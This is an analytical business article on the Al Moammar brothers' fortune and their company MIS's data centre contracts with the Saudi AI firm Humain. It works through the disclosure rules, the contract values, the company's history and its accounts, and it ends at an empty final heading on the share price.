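# The Al Moammar brothers' fortune and the MIS data centre contract with Humain

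## MIS, Humain and the report of August 2026

Ibrahim and Khalid Al Moammar are Saudi brothers who control Al Moammar Information Systems Co. (MIS), an IT and data centre company listed in Riyadh. On 26 August 2026, the Bloomberg reporters El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026), in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*, put the brothers' combined fortune at about $1.4 billion, from their stake of just over 50% in MIS. The company's shares had risen 87% since January. They reached a record that day, after MIS announced that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was enlarging a data centre project from 50 to 250 megawatts. The enlarged contract was worth more than 8.76 billion riyals (SAR), or $2.34 billion at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar. MIS had a market value of SAR 9.75 billion.

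One client had given MIS work priced at nearly the value of the company and about seven times its 2025 revenue. Whether the brothers' fortune lasts depends a good deal on who that client is and how firm the SAR 8.76 billion is.

### Humain and the fund behind it

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, just before a visit by President Trump. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025) reported that AI would feature prominently in the visit. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and the crown prince chairs both. PIF's announcement, which OMalia (2025) circulated in the United States in *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, said Humain would run data centres, sell cloud computing and build AI models, including an Arabic large language model, with customers in energy,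 health care, manufacturing and finance. Humain would also "streamline various data center initiatives" and buy the hardware. This was probably the most relevant part for a contractor like MIS, since it pointed to one well-funded buyer in place of several scattered programmes.

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, represented the company when it signed a partnership agreement with the communications ministry. According to MCIT (2026), the two will work with other government bodies under the agreement to make it easier to expand data centre projects.

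Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, reports that Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. According to official figures she cites, the kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Humain alone would have to build about four times that total by 2030 and roughly thirteen times by 2034. The 250 megawatts that MIS is to build equal more than half of the national capacity at the start of 2026 and about 13% of Humain's 2030 target.

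Humain maintains that it is on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran. There has also been some progress towards the later target. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Humain had picked an infrastructure contractor for a 6GW campus. However, the contractor is joining on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which normally means that it helps plan the job before anyone has settled the full design and price.

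PIF had about $900 billion in assets in September 2026. It is the main instrument of Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. By its own count, it had set up 103 companies between 2017 and Humain's launch. Part of the case for AI as one of the new industries is the country's location between three continents and its young population at ease with technology, both of which PIF's announcement mentioned.

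The energy argument is that a data centre turns electricity into computing, which can be sent down a cable far more cheaply than oil can be shipped by tanker. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026) reported that Rajit Nanda, who runs the Riyadh data centre developer DataVolt, expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years. Nanda sells data centres, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast. The case for growth at home is simpler. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, in a report that Hancock cites, counted 12 watts of data centre capacity per person in Saudi Arabia, compared with around 50 in the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

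Exporting computing requires foreign customers, and the evidence of demand from them is mixed. In October 2026 Humain announced a plan for up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with the chip designer Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed US customer. But in March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, which probably made long leases in the Gulf harder to sell. Funding is also tighter than it was at the launch. PIF wants the companies it owns to spend less, and Humain is looking for outside investors, partly, as Fortune (2026) reported, to pay for the 250 megawatts that MIS is building.

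### What a megawatt buys

The industry usually gives the size of a data centre in megawatts of electrical power, rather than floor area or number of machines, because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. AI chips draw a great deal of power and turn nearly all of it into heat, and the cooling plant uses more power to remove that heat.

Humain estimated that the 84 megawatts in its October plan would correspond to about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 320 chips per megawatt, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for supporting equipment. At this rough ratio, the original 50-megawatt MIS project would hold about 16,000 chips and the enlarged one about 80,000. The ratio will change, because the plan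 mixes two generations of Nvidia hardware and power demand per chip differs between generations.

At $2.34 billion for 250 megawatts, the MIS contract works out at about $9.4 million per megawatt. In October 2026 Humain invited bids to build a different, 100-megawatt centre in Riyadh, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated that contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. The comparison is weak evidence because MEED's figure is an estimate for a contract that had not been awarded, but it gives no sign that Humain is paying MIS an unusual price per megawatt, although the number of megawatts is unusual.

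### Building a data centre and renting one out

MIS does two kinds of work for Humain, and press reports sometimes run them together.

Under the SAR 8.76 billion contract, MIS designs and builds the data centres, and Humain owns them afterwards. In a design-and-build contract like this, the builder books revenue as the work advances, and the revenue stops when the work is finished unless the client orders more. The builder can take on a job much larger than itself, provided the client's payments keep pace with suppliers' bills. It also has to finish on time and within budget.

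In colocation, which some reports call hosting, the provider keeps the data centre and rents out space in it to clients, who bring their own computers. MIS's agreement with the oil company Aramco, for example, covers racks, cooling, power, connectivity and security for five years, with an option on two more, according to Telecompaper's *MIS wins Aramco contract to lease data centre infrastructure*. Colocation income is lower per year and lasts longer, but someone has to pay for the building before the first client moves in.

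Humain also rents from MIS. In October 2025 it awarded MIS a colocation project worth SAR 51.23 million, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). In June 2026 it awarded MIS a hosting contract worth more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue, as Mubasher reported in *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector*. The two companies signed another colocation deal in the week of the August expansion. The SAR 8.76 billion does not include any of these contracts.

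### Award, agreement, work order

A large Saudi project reaches the public in stages, and the same money can make news at each of them.

The first is the award, in which the client notifies a company that it has won. No contract exists yet, and dates can slip. Humain awarded MIS the original project on 23 December 2025, and the two sides expected to sign on 15 February 2026 but signed in March. The August news was also an award. Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" ترفع عقد "هيوماين" فوق 8.8 مليار* (2026) reported that MIS received the letter on 25 August and disclosed it the next day, saying that the work would proceed in phases but not how long it would take. When Bloomberg's article on the brothers came out, the letter was a day old and the two sides had not yet signed the enlarged contract.

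MIS and Humain signed the agreement in September, and Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" توقع عقدا مع "سدايا" بـ 64.6 مليون ريال* (2026) gave it the same value as the award. The agreement fixes the terms, but Humain starts each part of the job with a work order that has its own scope, value and duration. MIS received Work Order No. 1, for 50 megawatts, on 1 October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Moammar Receives First Work Order Under HUMAIN Agreement* (2026). The work orders are better evidence of when MIS will book revenue than the agreement's total value, because the client usually has some control over the pace under arrangements like this.

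The award MIS won from Humain in December and the original contract it signed in March were almost certainly for the same project. The two announcements had the same client, purpose and stated value, more than 155% of 2024 revenue. The project is easy to count twice because Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, referred to the December award as "a similar project" when it reported the March signing.

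### Why the contract values are percentages

MIS has not published the figure of SAR 8.76 billion. Journalists calculated it by multiplying the company's 2025 revenue by a percentage given in its August filing on Tadawul, the Saudi stock exchange. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* reported that the filing put the total at more than 689% of that revenue.

Two sets of rules from the Capital Market Authority, the Saudi securities regulator, produce this odd form. The first covers what a company must disclose. Under Article 65 of the Rules on the Offer of Securities and Continuing Obligations, as reproduced on the website RegAlert, a listed company must announce without delay any contract with revenues of 5% or more of its gross revenues in the last audited year. For MIS in 2026, that threshold was roughly SAR 64 million. The article also covers the unexpected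 termination of such a contract, so MIS would have to announce it if the Humain contract ended that way.

The second set, the Capital Market Authority's *Instructions for Companies' Announcements* (2006, last amended in September 2023), governs the wording. It contains one form for an award and another for a signed contract, and both require the value. A footnote lets the company give the value as an approximate percentage of annual revenue if competitive reasons prevent it from disclosing the sum and no related party (an insider, or a business tied to one) is involved. The approximate percentage may differ from the true one by at most 5%. In the regulator's example, a company with a contract worth 18% of revenue may announce that the contract "exceeds 15%".

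That example shows that the 5% limit must mean five percentage points, because 15 is three points below 18 but a sixth smaller in relative terms. This leaves a wide range for a small contract. Argaam's *Tharwah inks project contract with government entity* (2025) reports that Altharwah Albashariyyah, a Saudi training company, used the regulator's exact phrase for a government contract in October 2025. The true value could have been up to 20% of revenue, a third more than the stated minimum of 15%. For a contract at 689% of revenue, five points add less than 1% to the value. If MIS kept to the rule, the real figure lies between 689% and 694% of revenue, or between about SAR 8.76 billion and SAR 8.82 billion, so the riyal figures in the press, which are calculated minimums, are close to the true value.

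MIS had revenue of SAR 1.21 billion in 2024. Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025) derived the original contract's value, just under SAR 1.88 billion, by taking 155% of that revenue. Zawya reached the same number and labelled it as its own calculation. Small differences between outlets mostly come from rounding. For example, Al-Eqtisadiah put the enlarged contract at more than SAR 8.8 billion on the same day that El Chmouri and Sazonov put it at more than SAR 8.76 billion.

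In October 2026 MIS valued its first work order at more than 148% of 2025 revenue, whereas the earlier figure of 155% was based on 2024 revenue. Bloomberg's figure implies that 2025 revenue was about SAR 1.27 billion. Multiplying that by 1.48 gives SAR 1.88 billion, the same as before, so the price of the 50 megawatts had not changed.

Value-added tax makes a bigger difference than any of this. MIS's percentages for the Humain building work include it, as Argaam's *MIS wins project with HUMAIN worth over 155% of 2024 revenues* noted for the original award and Al-Eqtisadiah noted for the enlarged agreement. VAT in Saudi Arabia is 15%, and companies collect it for the state and don't count it as revenue. The filings therefore compare a sum that includes tax with a revenue figure that excludes it. Without the tax, SAR 8.76 billion becomes about SAR 7.6 billion, which is six times MIS's 2025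 revenue rather than seven.

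## MIS before Humain, 1979 to 2025

MIS booked its first revenue from building data centres in 2022, less than four years before Humain awarded it the 50-megawatt project. For most of its history it sold, installed and maintained computer systems made by other companies, largely for Saudi ministries, state companies and banks. Its earlier data centre projects were much smaller than the ones Humain has ordered.

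### Who founded the company

Mohammed Abdullah Al Moammar and two partners from outside the family founded MIS in Riyadh in November 1979, according to the prospectus MIS published in December 2018 ahead of its stock market listing. They called it Muhammad Al Moammar & Partners and traded as Computer Services Centre. Mohammed held 45%, Abdullah Al Moayyed 45% and Hamad Al Ajaji 10%. Neither Khalid nor Ibrahim, the brothers who control MIS, was a founder. Khalid was then in his twenties and a year away from an engineering degree at the University of Washington, and Ibrahim was about twelve.

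Khalid took a stake in April 1983, when both outside partners left. Al Moayyed transferred all his shares to Khalid, and Al Ajaji divided his between Khalid and Mohammed, leaving each with half the company. Khalid became chief executive that year and stayed until 2017. In 1992, a year after Ibrahim finished a business degree, Khalid and Mohammed each transferred a third of their shares to him. The company took its present name the same year.

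Mohammed's third of the company went to his heirs in November 2008. He was almost certainly Khalid and Ibrahim's brother. All three have the same patronymic, Abdullah, and the share register in the prospectus also suggests that they were brothers. One of Mohammed's heirs, Latifa Saud Al Moammar, received 277,750 of his 1,666,500 shares, exactly the one-sixth that Islamic inheritance law gives to the mother of someone who leaves children. After Latifa died, her own shares went to her heirs in 2017, and Khalid's and Ibrahim's holdings each rose by 61,720 shares, as one would expect if she was their mother too.

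Each brother inherited only 1.2% of the company, so "heirs" is a poor description of them too. Khalid comes closest to being a founder, since he joined in the company's fourth year and ran it for 34 years. The original partners put in SAR 1 million. Retained profits funded every later increase in share capital before the listing, bringing it to SAR 160 million in 2018.

### The listing and the board

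In March 2019 the shareholders sold 30% of MIS, or 4.8 million shares, to investors at SAR 45 each. Trading began on 24 April, according to Argaam's *MIS plans 10% cash dividend for H1 2019* (2019). MIS was the first IT company on the main Saudi market, which then had 201 listed companies, according to a stock exchange statement in Zawya's *Tadawul listing Al Moammar Information Systems Company in the Main Market*.

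The offer price valued the whole company at SAR 720 million, compared with SAR 9.75 billion in August 2026. The existing shareholders were selling their own shares, so MIS received none of the SAR 216 million that investors paid and gained no new capital for anything as expensive as a data centre. The sellers expected to divide about SAR 201 million after costs. The two brothers sold 3.17 million shares for SAR 143 million before costs, which reduced their combined holding from 66% to 46%, a little below the level that Bloomberg reported in 2026.

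Al Moammars held three of the five board seats when MIS listed. Khalid had been chairman and Ibrahim vice-chairman since May 2016. The third Al Moammar on the board was Abdullah Muhammad, who shares his name with one of Mohammed's heirs. The other two directors were independent. The brothers gave up their executive jobs in 2017, and since then MIS has had chief executives from outside the family, Ziad Murtaja at the time of the listing and Abdullah Al-Ghamdi by 2025.

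### Selling other companies' technology

MIS was a systems integrator. It bought hardware and software from manufacturers such as Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, made the parts work together for a client and then maintained the system. It did not develop or own any of the technology. In mid-2018, 582 of its 719 employees worked in the operation and maintenance unit, which places staff with clients. MIS usually hired the previous contractor's staff when it won a maintenance contract, and it dismissed the staff or passed them on to the next contractor when it lost one.

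The biggest client between 2015 and mid-2018 was Aramco, which bought SAR 150 million of goods and services. The Ministry of Municipal and Rural Affairs followed with SAR 140 million and the telecoms company STC with SAR 129 million. The clients also included several banks, among them Al Rajhi Bank, which spent SAR 66 million. No client accounted for more than 5.7% of sales, and the ten largest together made up 37.6%. But MIS depended on the Saudi state as a whole. Ministries, agencies and state-controlled companies accounted for 68% of sales in the first half of 2018. A budget cut across government would have hurt MIS badly, but losing any one client would not have. Losing Humain would hurt it badly now, because Humain has placed an order worth several years' revenue.

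MIS had thin profit margins. In the first half of 2018, its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of the work) was 11.7% of sales and its net profit was 3.4%. The market research firm IDC, which MIS hired for the prospectus, expected Saudi spending on information and communications technology to grow by just 4.6% a year until 2021. MIS planned to move into better-paid work such as cloud computing, artificial intelligence and information security, and the directors affirmed that they did not intend to change the nature of the business fundamentally.

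Two and a half years later they were planning data centres. The technical step was fairly small, because one of the company's units already supplied servers, storage, racks and power equipment to clients' data centres. Raising the money was harder, because even one small data centre would cost many times the value of the company's long-term assets. MIS had described itself to investors as "asset light", and in mid-2018 those assets were SAR 10.9 million, or 1.2% of its total assets.

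### A fund that owns the buildings

The solution was to have somebody else own the data centres. In June 2021 MIS signed a memorandum with Saudi Fransi Capital, the investment arm of Banque Saudi Fransi, to create a private fund for the purpose. Data Center Dynamics' *MIS, Saudi Fransi Capital establish new fund to build data centers* reported that the partners hoped to start with about SAR 700 million and eventually reach SAR 3.5 billion. Ibrahim Al Moammar, speaking for MIS, expected 12 megawatts in the first phase and up to 90 megawatts if the fund reached its full size.

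Under the contracts that followed in July, the fund would own six data centres of 4 megawatts each, with a total budget of SAR 1.2 billion, according to Argaam's *MIS, Saudi Fransi Capital sign agreements to develop, design, manage data center* (2021). MIS would design and build the centres, hand them over ready to use, and then manage them for at least 15 years. It would receive 10% of the budget, or about SAR 120 million, for development and design, paid partly in cash and partly in units of the fund. It would also profit from the construction. Once the centres opened, it would get 7% of their operating revenue as a management fee.

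So most of what MIS earns from the fund comes during construction. The management fee is smaller but should last much longer, and the units give MIS a minority share in the buildings, which the agreement capped at 10% of the fund. The partners named the fund Saudi Data Center Fund 1 and set a target size of SAR 1.5 billion at its launch, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sees first private fund to build data centers*.

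MIS is also the fund's exclusive leasing agent, so the contracts it announces can look larger than their value to MIS. In 2024 MIS and the fund signed a ten-year lease with Microsoft, which MIS valued at more than half of its 2023 revenue. Eye of Riyadh's *MIS signs contract to lease data center* explains that MIS was a party because it is the agent and manager for the fund's six centres. Half of 2023 revenue is roughly SAR 725 million, but most of the rent presumably belongs to the fund. On the 2021 terms, a 7% fee on that sum would bring MIS about SAR 5 million a year over the ten years, plus whatever it earns for finding the tenant. Microsoft also has an option to increase its reserved capacity to as much as three times the initial amount, which would mean more building work.

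The same caution applies to Humain's first hosting contract, from October 2025. Al-Ghamdi has said that MIS would host Humain's technology jointly with Saudi Fransi Capital, by then called BSF Capital, in the fund's Sahayeb data centres.

In 2024 BSF Capital signed a letter of intent for up to 64 megawatts of extra capacity, at an estimated SAR 1.85 billion to SAR 2.5 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Saudi's MIS partners with BSF Capital to increase data center capacity*. By July 2025 the fund's planned expansion had grown to as much as 112 megawatts over 36 months. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's MIS signs framework deal to add 112 MW* reported that MIS was still developing the first 32 megawatts, and that the new agreement had no price because its value would depend on notices from the fund to start each part. In Argaam's *MIS CEO says data center expansion among largest in region*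 (2025), Al-Ghamdi called the expansion one of the largest of its kind in the region. He attributed the demand to AI, and one of his examples was Humain's agreements with the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, although MIS had not yet won any work from Humain.

The first notice, in November 2025, covered 72 of the 112 megawatts and about SAR 3 billion of work. Zawya's *Al Moammar to begin 72MW data centre expansion project for Saudi fund* gave a timetable for only 24 megawatts, which would bring in revenue from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. MIS promised details of the other 48 within six months. The Humain agreement of September 2026 works in much the same way, so MIS entered it with some experience of how slowly the work in a large contract can be scheduled.

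In July 2026 MIS and the fund signed a memorandum to study three more data centres, in Riyadh, Dammam and Jeddah. Their combined capacity is also about 48 megawatts, but they appear to be a separate plan, since Sharikat Mubasher's *MIS, Saudi Fransi Capital sign MoU to develop 48MW data centers* describes them as additional centres, whereas the November notice was for enlarging existing ones.

The fund budgeted SAR 50 million per megawatt for its six original centres and about SAR 42 million per megawatt for the 72-megawatt expansion. Humain is paying about SAR 35 million per megawatt, including VAT. The lower price suggests that MIS can't count on earning the margins it made on the fund's buildings. It doesn't show that MIS has underpriced the Humain work, because larger projects usually cost less per megawatt and the three figures may not cover the same things.

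### Edarat

Some of the work on these projects goes to Edarat Communications and Information Technology, a smaller company in which MIS owns a 30% stake. Edarat manages telecoms networks and sets up hosting and cloud infrastructure. In 2018 Khalid was its chairman and Ibrahim a director, and both had been on its board since 2008.

MIS originally owned half of Edarat, and three individuals owned a sixth each. When Edarat listed on Nomu, the Saudi exchange's market for smaller companies, MIS planned to reduce its stake to 40%, according to Argaam's *Edarat Communication issues registration document for direct listing on Nomu* (2022). In March 2024 MIS sold another 10% of the company for SAR 61.5 million, to help Edarat qualify for the main market. Argaam's *MIS sells 25% stake in Edarat in SAR 61.5M deal* (2024) put the gain at SAR 57.6 million (the 25% in the headline refers to a quarter of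 MIS's own holding). At the same price the remaining 30% would have been worth about SAR 184 million, but Al-Ghamdi listed it at SAR 24 million among MIS's investments in November 2025.

The two companies also do substantial business with each other. Edarat's *Related Parties Transactions for the fiscal year ending Dec 31, 2025* (2026) shows that Edarat provided MIS with SAR 77.6 million of services in 2025, about 8% of MIS's direct costs that year, and bought SAR 6.1 million of services from MIS. Al-Ghamdi, MIS's chief executive, chairs Edarat's board. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, and Edarat disclosed it and put the transactions to a shareholder vote, as Saudi company law requires.

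Edarat moved further into the data centre business in October 2025 by buying 40% of National Excellence, a data centre subsidiary that MIS had owned outright, for SAR 400,000, according to Argaam's *Edarat acquires 40% stake in MIS subsidiary* (2025). Edarat also finds smaller tenants for the fund's centres. In the same month, it signed a three-year, SAR 16.5 million hosting contract with the Saudi arm of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, under a marketing agreement with MIS and BSF Capital, Argaam's *Edarat inks SAR 16.5M data center deal with SenseTime* (2025) reported.

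### The accounts for 2023 to 2025

Data centres more than doubled MIS's revenue, from SAR 639 million in 2021 to SAR 1,460 million in 2023. The unit that Argaam labels "data sector" brought in SAR 642 million of the 2023 total. It first appears in Argaam's figures in the second quarter of 2022 and almost certainly contains the building work for the fund. Its revenue was uneven, as construction income tends to be, with SAR 252 million in the first quarter of 2023 and SAR 65 million in the last quarter of 2024.

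| SAR million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,460 | 1,213 | 1,272 |
| Gross profit | 246 | 258 | 298 |
| Gross profit as share of revenue | 16.8% | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| Net profit | 14 | 122 | 96 |
| Net profit without unusual items, by Argaam's count | 107 | 49 | 50 |

Gross profit rose every year, but net profit rose from almost nothing to SAR 122 million and then fell. Most of these swings came from bills that MIS doubted it could collect and from gains on its investments.

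MIS lost SAR 69.4 million in the third quarter of 2023, after a profit of SAR 49.5 million in the previous quarter. TRENDS MENA's *MIS net profit $7.1m in 9M 2023* attributed the fall in profit to larger write-downs on contract assets and trade receivables. Money that clients owe for completed work is a contract asset until MIS can invoice it, and a trade receivable after that. If MIS doubts that it will receive the full amount, it has to make a provision, which reduces profit immediately.

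It happened again in 2025, when provisions of this kind rose by SAR 60 million, equal to a fifth of the year's gross profit. This was one of the main reasons net profit fell by 21% although revenue grew. MIS described the provisions as non-cash, and no money does leave the company when it makes one. But by then it has usually paid its suppliers and staff for the work, often with borrowed money.

Some of these provisions seem likely to involve government bodies and state companies, given their share of sales. Such clients rarely go bankrupt, so the trouble in those cases was probably late payment or disagreement over what they owed. MIS told investors in 2018 that government contracts come with slow internal approvals and strict terms that are hard to negotiate, and that clients can cancel, postpone or shrink a project. A contractor can do little about a client that pays late if it is also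 the most likely source of new work. The risk grows with the size of the contract. If MIS failed to collect 5% of the Humain contract's value without VAT, it would lose about SAR 380 million. That is more than its shareholders' equity, the value of what it owns minus what it owes, which was SAR 346 million at the end of 2025.

Debt leaves MIS less able to wait for payment. It had net debt of about SAR 1.19 billion, more than three times its equity, judging by the gap between its market value and enterprise value (market value plus debt minus cash) in Argaam's figures after the 2025 results. Equity fell by SAR 75 million during 2025 despite a SAR 96 million profit, so roughly SAR 170 million must have left equity, most likely as dividends.

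The good result for 2024 owed a lot to one-off gains. Argaam reported that SAR 77 million of MIS's SAR 122 million net profit in the first nine months came from selling the Edarat shares and from a higher valuation of its data centre fund units. MIS made almost nothing in the fourth quarter. In 2025 it recorded SAR 78 million of fair value gains, which are increases in the estimated worth of investments. Argaam removed only SAR 46 million of unusual gains to reach its SAR 50 million figure for that year, so the figure may well overstate what the ordinary business earned, even allowing for the provisions.

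Some of the investment gains came from American AI companies. In January 2024 the board set aside SAR 40 million for stakes in such companies, and MIS bought $5 million of OpenAI shares from OpenAI employees at an $86 billion valuation, according to Zawya's *Saudi's Al Moammar Information Systems invests $5mln in OpenAI Inc*. It sold the stake in February 2025 for $8.4 million, a gain of SAR 12.8 million, according to Argaam's *MIS sells entire investment in OpenAI, achieves capital gain of SAR 12.8M* (2025). Later that year it sold a stake in Anthropic for $9.33 million, according to Maceda, in *Saudi IT group MIS fully divests investment in US AI firm Anthropic*, and one in Elon Musk's xAI for $4.24 million, according to Waya Media's *Saudi's MIS Sells Entire xAI Stake for USD 4.24M*. The three sales made a combined profit of about $10.9 million, or SAR 41 million, which was useful for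 a company of this size but is not the main source of the brothers' fortune.

### The backlog in November 2025

On 4 November 2025 Al-Ghamdi said that MIS had a backlog of nearly SAR 9.4 billion, more than seven times its revenue for that year. Backlog normally means work that a company has won but not yet carried out, but his count was broader. Argaam's *MIS secures over SAR 3B in new contracts* (2025) lists SAR 3.5 billion in signed contracts in the core business, SAR 750 million in awards not yet signed, and SAR 1.5 billion in framework agreements that still depended on work orders. Al-Ghamdi also expected about SAR 2.5 billion from data centre projects with the fund, which had not yet sent its first notice to start on the expansion. Even with that sum included, the parts add up to SAR 8.25 billion, which leaves more than SAR 1 billion of the total unexplained.

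The SAR 3.5 billion was therefore the more cautious starting figure, and it was still nearly three years of revenue. The data centre estimate turned out to be low, if anything, because the fund put 72 megawatts alone at about SAR 3 billion in its notice later that month.

Al-Ghamdi was less reliable on profit. He blamed the weaker result for the first nine months on temporary factors, which were SAR 12 million of losses at subsidiaries, SAR 10 million of higher provisions and SAR 23 million of increased financing costs. He expected strong growth in revenue and profit in the fourth quarter. Revenue for the quarter rose by 10%. Net profit was SAR 4.8 million, ten times the very low figure of a year earlier but below the SAR 7 million that the brokerage U-Capital had forecast. By his account, provisions had increased by SAR 10 million after nine months, but the increase reached SAR 60 million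 by the end of the year.

None of the SAR 9.4 billion came from the Humain building project. Humain awarded MIS that contract seven weeks after Al-Ghamdi gave the figure.

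## The Humain contracts and the share price, October 2025 to August 2026

MIS's first contract with Humain was worth about 4% of a year's revenue. Ten months later, Humain had awarded it building work worth almost seven times a year's revenue. In late April 2026, MIS's shares cost about the same as at the start of the year, although it had signed the SAR 1.88 billion building contract in March. They then rose 84% before MIS disclosed the much larger expansion.

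| Work for Humain | Award disclosed | Contract signed | Value with VAT | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | 27 October 2025 | About a month later | SAR 51.23 million | 60 months |
| Building 50 MW | 23 December 2025 | 4 March 2026 | Over SAR 1.88 billion | 12 months |
| Hosting | 22 June 2026 | Probably August 2026 | Over SAR 381.6 million | Probably 5 years |
| Building 250 MW, including the first 50 | 26 August 2026 | September 2026 | Over SAR 8.76 billion | Not given in August |

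### A small lease and a large building

Humain chose MIS for the colocation project on 20 October 2025. Argaam reported that MIS received the award letter a week later and disclosed it the same day. The project was for a "high-density AI cluster", which means racks of closely packed AI chips that need far more power and cooling than ordinary racks. MIS signed for 60 months and expected the first revenue before the end of 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *المعمر" توسع مشاريعها مع "هيوماين" بترسية تشكل 30% من إيراداتها* (2026). Spread evenly over the term, the contract's SAR 51.23 million comes to about SAR 9 million a year without VAT, or 0.7% of MIS's 2025 revenue.

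MIS probably had no duty to announce a contract of that size, which was below the regulator's threshold of 5% of annual revenue, but it did so and gave the value in riyals. It also gave an exact sum for an order from the Ministry of Education in April 2026, which Saudi Exchange's *Al Moammar Information Systems Co* lists at SAR 114,553,137.60. MIS seems to use percentages only for its large data centre deals, including the 2024 lease to Microsoft and every later Humain contract.

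The building award of December 2025 was about 37 times the size of the colocation contract. MIS signed the building contract on 4 March 2026, later than planned, and told the exchange the next day, according to *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN to build AI* (Ismail, 2026). The contract runs for 12 months, and MIS expected it to affect results from the second quarter of 2026. It is worth about SAR 1.64 billion without VAT, 29% more than MIS's total revenue in 2025.

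Humain's timetable of 50 megawatts in a year was demanding for MIS, which had no record of building that fast. In July 2025, four years after its first contracts with the Saudi Fransi Capital fund, MIS was still developing the fund's first 32 megawatts. It was also due to add another 24 megawatts for the fund while it worked for Humain. The fund may have built slowly because it wanted tenants first, in which case the earlier pace is weak evidence of how fast MIS can build.

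### One hosting contract or two

On 22 June 2026 Humain awarded MIS a hosting contract worth, including VAT, more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue. Al-Eqtisadiah calculated this as more than SAR 381.6 million. The regulator's rule allows the stated percentage to be up to five percentage points too low, so the contract could be worth as much as SAR 445 million. Mubasher reported that the two companies expected to sign it on 22 September.

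MIS and Humain signed a hosting contract four weeks before that date. Mubasher's *"المعمر" توقع عقد خدمات استضافة مراكز بيانات مع "هيوماين" لمدة 5 سنوات*, online by the afternoon of 25 August, reported a five-year contract for data centre hosting services. El Chmouri and Sazonov also mentioned a colocation deal signed that week, separate from the expansion.

This was probably the June award. The client and the description of the service match, and MIS had signed its only earlier hosting contract with Humain the previous autumn. The main doubt is the early date, since the building contract had slipped by more than two weeks. If the contracts are the same, MIS and any partners will receive at least SAR 66 million a year (about 5% of MIS's 2025 revenue), excluding VAT, for five years. Some of that may belong to the Saudi Fransi Capital fund, as with the fund's other leases. If the contracts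 are different, Humain is renting more from MIS than the table shows.

### From 50 to 250 megawatts

MIS gave the value of the enlarged building project as more than 689% of its 2025 revenue. That revenue was SAR 1,272.4 million, according to Saudi Exchange, so the calculation is:

6.89 × SAR 1,272.4 million = SAR 8,767 million

Al-Eqtisadiah described this as the total value of the contract after the expansion, so it should include the original 50 megawatts. The first work order, for 50 megawatts at more than 148% of 2025 revenue, supports this reading. Akhbaar24's *إم آي إس" تستلم أمر العمل الأول من "هيوماين" بقدرة 50 ميغاواط* reported that revenue from the order had begun in the second quarter, months before MIS received it in October. This makes sense only if the order covers the same 50 megawatts that MIS had been building since the spring.

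The new work announced in August was worth SAR 6.88 billion, or about 541% of 2025 revenue. Adding the March contract to the August total would give SAR 10.6 billion, but this figure would count the first 50 megawatts twice.

The subtraction also shows that Humain is paying about SAR 37.7 million per megawatt for the first 50 megawatts and SAR 34.4 million for the other 200. Both percentages are minimums, so the discount could be between about 8% and 12%. A builder that repeats a design and buys equipment in larger quantities can often charge less without losing profit. MIS could also have accepted a thinner margin to win the larger job, and the prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

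While the two sides finished the contract, which they expected to sign within two weeks, MIS was to start on the engineering, purchasing and construction that Humain approved. Humain would approve the work piece by piece, which limited what MIS could spend before the contract was signed but still left some risk for a company with little equity and a lot of debt.

MIS told investors that the first phase was still on schedule. It did not give the duration of the enlarged contract or say when the extra work would start to affect its results. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the additional 200 megawatts would consist of several data centres built in phases, which could follow very different timetables. At the pace of the first contract, 50 megawatts a year, the new work would take four years and bring in about SAR 1.5 billion a year excluding VAT. If MIS did all of it in one year, it would book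 about SAR 6 billion, nearly five times its 2025 revenue, but would need far more staff, equipment and credit at once. Investors who bought the shares on 26 August knew roughly how much Humain would pay, but had little idea how many years the payments would be spread over.

### Al-Ghamdi's aim of 20%

Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the chief executive of MIS, discussed the Humain project with Argaam after the award. Argaam headlined *رئيس إم آي إس لـ أرقام* with MIS's aim to win 20% of the opportunities to build data centres.

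How ambitious this is depends on what he was counting. Humain alone aims for 1,900 megawatts by 2030. A fifth of that would be 380 megawatts. MIS had already won 250, so it would need another 130, worth about SAR 4.5 billion at the price of the expansion. A fifth of Humain's 6-gigawatt target for 2034 would be 1,200 megawatts, almost five times what MIS had won. Other clients' projects would add to either figure.

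It was an aim, and MIS had no contracts for the rest of it. Al-Ghamdi had also been too optimistic about profit in the last quarter of 2025. But the aim matters because the contracts MIS had already won can't easily account for its share price by August.

### The share price in 2026

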